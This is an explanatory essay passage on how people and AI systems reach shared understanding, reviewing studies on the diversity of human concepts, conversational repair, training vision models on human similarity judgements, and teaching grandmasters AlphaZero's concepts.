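Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States and had half judge animals and the other half politicians. Each person got one target word, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question appeared twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

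People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't just guessing. Marti and colleagues then grouped the people who had judged each word by how similarly they answered, using a statistical method that adds a group only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They then applied a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the wider population.

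If a share sᵢ of the population has variant i, two people picked at random have the same variant with probability Σ sᵢ². For example, if half the population has one variant and five other variants have 10% each, the probability is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30. Marti and colleagues' estimates of this probability ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

The participants were mostly unaware of these differences. They guessed that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Their guesses rose reliably only when actual agreement was higher than that.

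However, people can share the same idea of what a finch is and still give different answers about finches. One person might compare animals by size and another by where they live, and both could still pick out the same birds at a feeder. Marti and colleagues found similar numbers of groups when they asked another 1,000 people yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", but those answers are ambiguous too. People agreed that seals are slippery and disagreed about whether they are graceful, which might be a disagreement about seals or about the word "graceful".

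The study therefore shows that people place finches differently among other animals, not that most people mean different things by "finch". Yet people talk about finches without much trouble. If people can understand each other without identical models, we shouldn't demand them of a person and a machine.

### Reaching an understanding during an exchange

*Conceptual Alignment* (Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, 2016) explains how people with different knowledge can still understand each other. It describes two people as conceptually aligned when their mental representations have become "sufficiently compatible", despite their different experiences. For example, two people can talk about the same coffee cup while seeing it from different sides and knowing different things about it. Understanding is mutual when each person infers that they agree.

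On this account, people create much of the compatibility as they talk. Stolk and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a barman for "a cup of joe" and hears that the bar is closing in five. The customer adds a second cup for his wife, and the barman says, "That'll be a fiver." The customer easily works out that "fiver" refers to the price of the coffees, not the five minutes until closing, because both men have been keeping track of the same situation.

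To study this without an existing language, they used a game in which each of two players controls a shape on a small grid. Only one player knows where both shapes should end up, and has five seconds to convey it by moving their own shape. If the partner's triangle belongs in the bottom right corner, pointing left, the player might pause in that corner and then wiggle. Some pairs came to use the number of wiggles to mean the number of quarter turns, while others showed the direction without wiggling. The same movement could mean different things to different pairs, or even to the same pair in different rounds.

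Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues scanned both players at once in *Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning* (2014). When partners had to work out new signals, activity in part of the right temporal lobe rose and fell together in both of them. This did not happen when they used signals they had already settled on, or between players from different pairs. The changes were too slow to be responses to individual movements.

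Stolk, Verhagen and Toni present this as evidence against theories that tie meaning to signals, including, in their view, Friston and Frith's work on hermeneutics. The criticism is only partly fair, because the birds' slow attractor also continues between chirps. A more important difference is that the birds started with the same equations, while the players had to invent their signals. As with the storyteller and her listeners, the scans don't show that synchrony produces understanding.

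Their definition of mutual understanding also has a weakness. It requires each person to infer that they agree, but Marti and colleagues' participants made roughly that inference whether or not it was true.

### Three thresholds and a double-walled kettle

If shared understanding doesn't require identical models, the least demanding alternative is agreement on whatever matters for the task. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* (2025) distinguishes this agreement from shared understanding in general, and *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement. The woman and the chatbot met this standard once they agreed to use the handle, but a chatbot that recommended the handle for every kettle, hot or cold, would have met it too.

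A more demanding standard is that the two parties can notice and correct misunderstandings. People do this routinely. Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single Mindedness*, report that repairs occur every few turns in conversation. Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod (2023), in *Mechanisms of alignment*, add that speakers monitor and comment on whether they see things the same way. Gandolfi and colleagues expect abstract concepts to need more of this than objects that both speakers can look at.

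We could also require the two to agree about cases they have never discussed. To see how this differs from repair, suppose the woman buys a double-walled kettle, whose outside stays cool while the water boils. She asks three chatbots whether she can steady it with her free hand as she pours.

| Chatbot | Its first answer | Its answer when she says the wall feels cool |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keep your hand off the body and use the handle | Repeats the warning |
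| B | Keep your hand off the body and use the handle | Asks whether the kettle has two walls, then says that the outside is safe but the lid isn't |
| C | The outside should be cool, but the lid will burn you | Agrees |

All three chatbots help her make tea without getting burnt, so they all pass the test of agreement on the task. Chatbot A fails the other two tests. Chatbot B can repair a misunderstanding but doesn't predict what the new kettle will be like, whereas C does. But suppose she asks about "the little one", meaning her other kettle, and C thinks she means the lid. If C keeps talking about lids however puzzled her replies become, it agrees with her about unfamiliar kettles but can't repair a misunderstanding.

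Repair can make up for a good deal of disagreement. Write q for the proportion of new cases in which two parties would differ, and d for the proportion of those differences that they discover in time. The proportion of new cases in which a misunderstanding goes uncorrected is then

q(1 − d)

A pair that differs in 10% of cases but catches nine out of ten differences is left with as many misunderstandings as a pair that differs in 1% of cases and catches none. Catching differences may be how people understand each other despite having such varied concepts. It is less clear that people catch their misunderstandings with machines. In one tangram experiment, players did badly with a version of GPT-5, yet most of them took it for a person.

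Some misunderstandings also give no warning. Water microwaved in a smooth mug can pass its boiling point without bubbling, then erupt when someone drops in a teabag. If the chatbot relies on bubbles to tell whether water has reached its boiling point, the woman may discover the mistake only when the water scalds her.

For an ordinary kettle, it is probably enough for the person and the machine to agree on the task and have a reliable way to repair mistakes. When a mistake would be hard to notice or impossible to undo, they need to agree in advance about unfamiliar cases.

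### Understanding without agreement

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, proposes a standard that doesn't require agreement at all. One party understands another if it can process the other's state within its own model without breaking down. An alignment map, Φ, translates the sender's state T into a state T̃ that the receiver can use:

T̃ = Φ(T | θ, ζ)

Here θ and ζ describe how the receiver tends to process information and form representations. The processing succeeds if T̃ causes a prediction error below some threshold, or if the error is above the threshold but the receiver is inclined to explore it instead of rejecting it. The woman may have been surprised to hear that a kettle stops steaming long before it is safe to hold. She still understood the chatbot in Takahashi's sense if she tried to work out how that could be true, even if she remained unconvinced.

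Translation usually loses something, and Takahashi calls this the transformation loss:

ΔI = I(T; Y) − I(T̃; Y)

Y is whatever the sender was trying to estimate, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose the woman sorts kettles into three equally common categories: safe, needing care, and painful to touch. If she wants to know which of the three a kettle is, her category gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A chatbot that merges the last two into "hot" keeps about 0.92 bits and loses about 0.67. But if she only wants to know whether a kettle is safe, merging the other two loses nothing.

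The loss therefore depends on the sender's purpose, as it should, but Takahashi's condition for understanding puts no limit on the loss. The man who heard "she's boiling" and thought of the kettle processed what his wife said without difficulty or breakdown. He connected it with something he knew about and could have gone on to make tea. Yet the transformation loss would have been total, because his belief about the kettle would have told him nothing about anyone's fever.

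A better standard would require both smooth processing and a small loss for the purpose at hand. That would be hard to check with a person and a chatbot, because calculating the loss requires knowing the sender's state as well as the receiver's. The woman would have to estimate the loss from the chatbot's answers. Takahashi's proposal is a theory, and he leaves most of the testing to later work.

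### Training machines on human judgements

If a model's overlap with people isn't enough, its developers can try to increase it, but making the model larger doesn't reliably do this. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger image models classified pictures better but didn't consistently match human similarity judgements more closely.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained vision models on the judgements themselves. They started with the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that people had made with pictures. They took one model's embedding x of each picture and learned an adjustment,

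x′ = Wx + b

that would reproduce people's choices and how uncertain people were about them. They also kept W close to a simple rescaling, so that pictures that had been neighbours mostly stayed neighbours. The adjusted model then judged ten million new trios of photographs, and Muttenthaler and colleagues trained other vision models to give similar judgements.

They tested the results on a new set of human choices. A model that guessed would match people 33% of the time.

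| What the choice depends on | Models before training | Models after training | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Which picture is from another category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Training improved the broad categories most. Before training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The trained models scored higher on agreement with people than people did with each other, because the researchers compared the models with the majority's choice, which is easier to match than one particular person's.

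An earlier version of the paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), compared the trained model with a control that had the same starting point but lacked the human alignment, using 200 pairs of images on which the two disagreed most. People's ratings of how similar the images in each pair were consistently matched the human-aligned model better. This is better evidence than a high average score on ordinary pictures, because the pairs were chosen to separate the two models.

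After the training, the models also did better at learning a category from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. They became less certain about the choices that took people longer, and for broad categories the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5. That would be useful for repair, because a partner that is unsure in the same places as people has some indication of when to ask a question.

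All this brings the models closer to an average person. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may vary between individuals and cultures. If people vary as much as Marti and colleagues found, the average may be a poor guide to the woman with the kettle. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgements contain mistakes, which it might be better for a machine not to copy.

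### Teaching people what a machine has learnt

Overlap can also grow when people learn a machine's concepts. The clearest experiment used AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. Because AlphaZero had never seen a human game, this gives the convergence view some support, though people did invent chess.

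Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented each concept as a direction v in its activations. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and chooses one. Write z⁺ₜ for its activations at step t of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a worse one. They searched for the v with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero, such that

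v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

A direction that meets this condition corresponds to something more present in the better plan. They reversed the inequality for something the better plan avoids. They could then find other positions in which the same direction separated good plans from bad ones, and use those positions as examples of the concept.

Most of the directions the researchers found did not represent concepts worth teaching. To test each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

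Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without explanations or labels, before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

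In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. Without the pawn advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. A grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four new ones.

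The second set of puzzles was new, so the grandmasters couldn't have succeeded just by remembering solutions they had seen. But they might have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this experienced look for such moves anyway. They could have tested it by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. They made a similar comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. They describe the study as a proof of concept, since it had only four players and a few puzzles per concept.

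It also leaves open what the grandmasters learnt. Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so a grandmaster who solves a new puzzle may not be using AlphaZero's concept. Nobody could check this by asking the grandmaster to define the concept, because Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them.

### Concepts without words

New words might help build more overlap. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Hewitt and colleagues that adds a word to a language model's vocabulary to stand for one of the model's concepts. "Machine good", for example, could mean what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ slightly from what people call good. People and the model could then use the word in conversation.

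Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might call one of its ideas "super_chess_37", work out what a player already understands, set puzzles just beyond that level and answer questions. Such a tutor could use examples and corrections to teach people what belongs in a machine's category, which a word like Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish" can't do by itself. But the approach depends on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues accept that other methods may be better suited to high-stakes cases in which a model might be deceptive.

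A tutor of this kind could also explain only what it could put into words. If something in a chatbot's activations affected its advice but not its explanation of that advice, the woman couldn't discover it by asking. She would have to infer it from what the chatbot did, much as the grandmasters had to learn from AlphaZero's moves.

Even a sincere explanation could mislead her. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble familiar ones, because the words already refer to existing ideas. If the chatbot's category of "hot" included angry geese, the chatbot would probably still define the word much as a dictionary does, and she would have no reason to suspect a difference.
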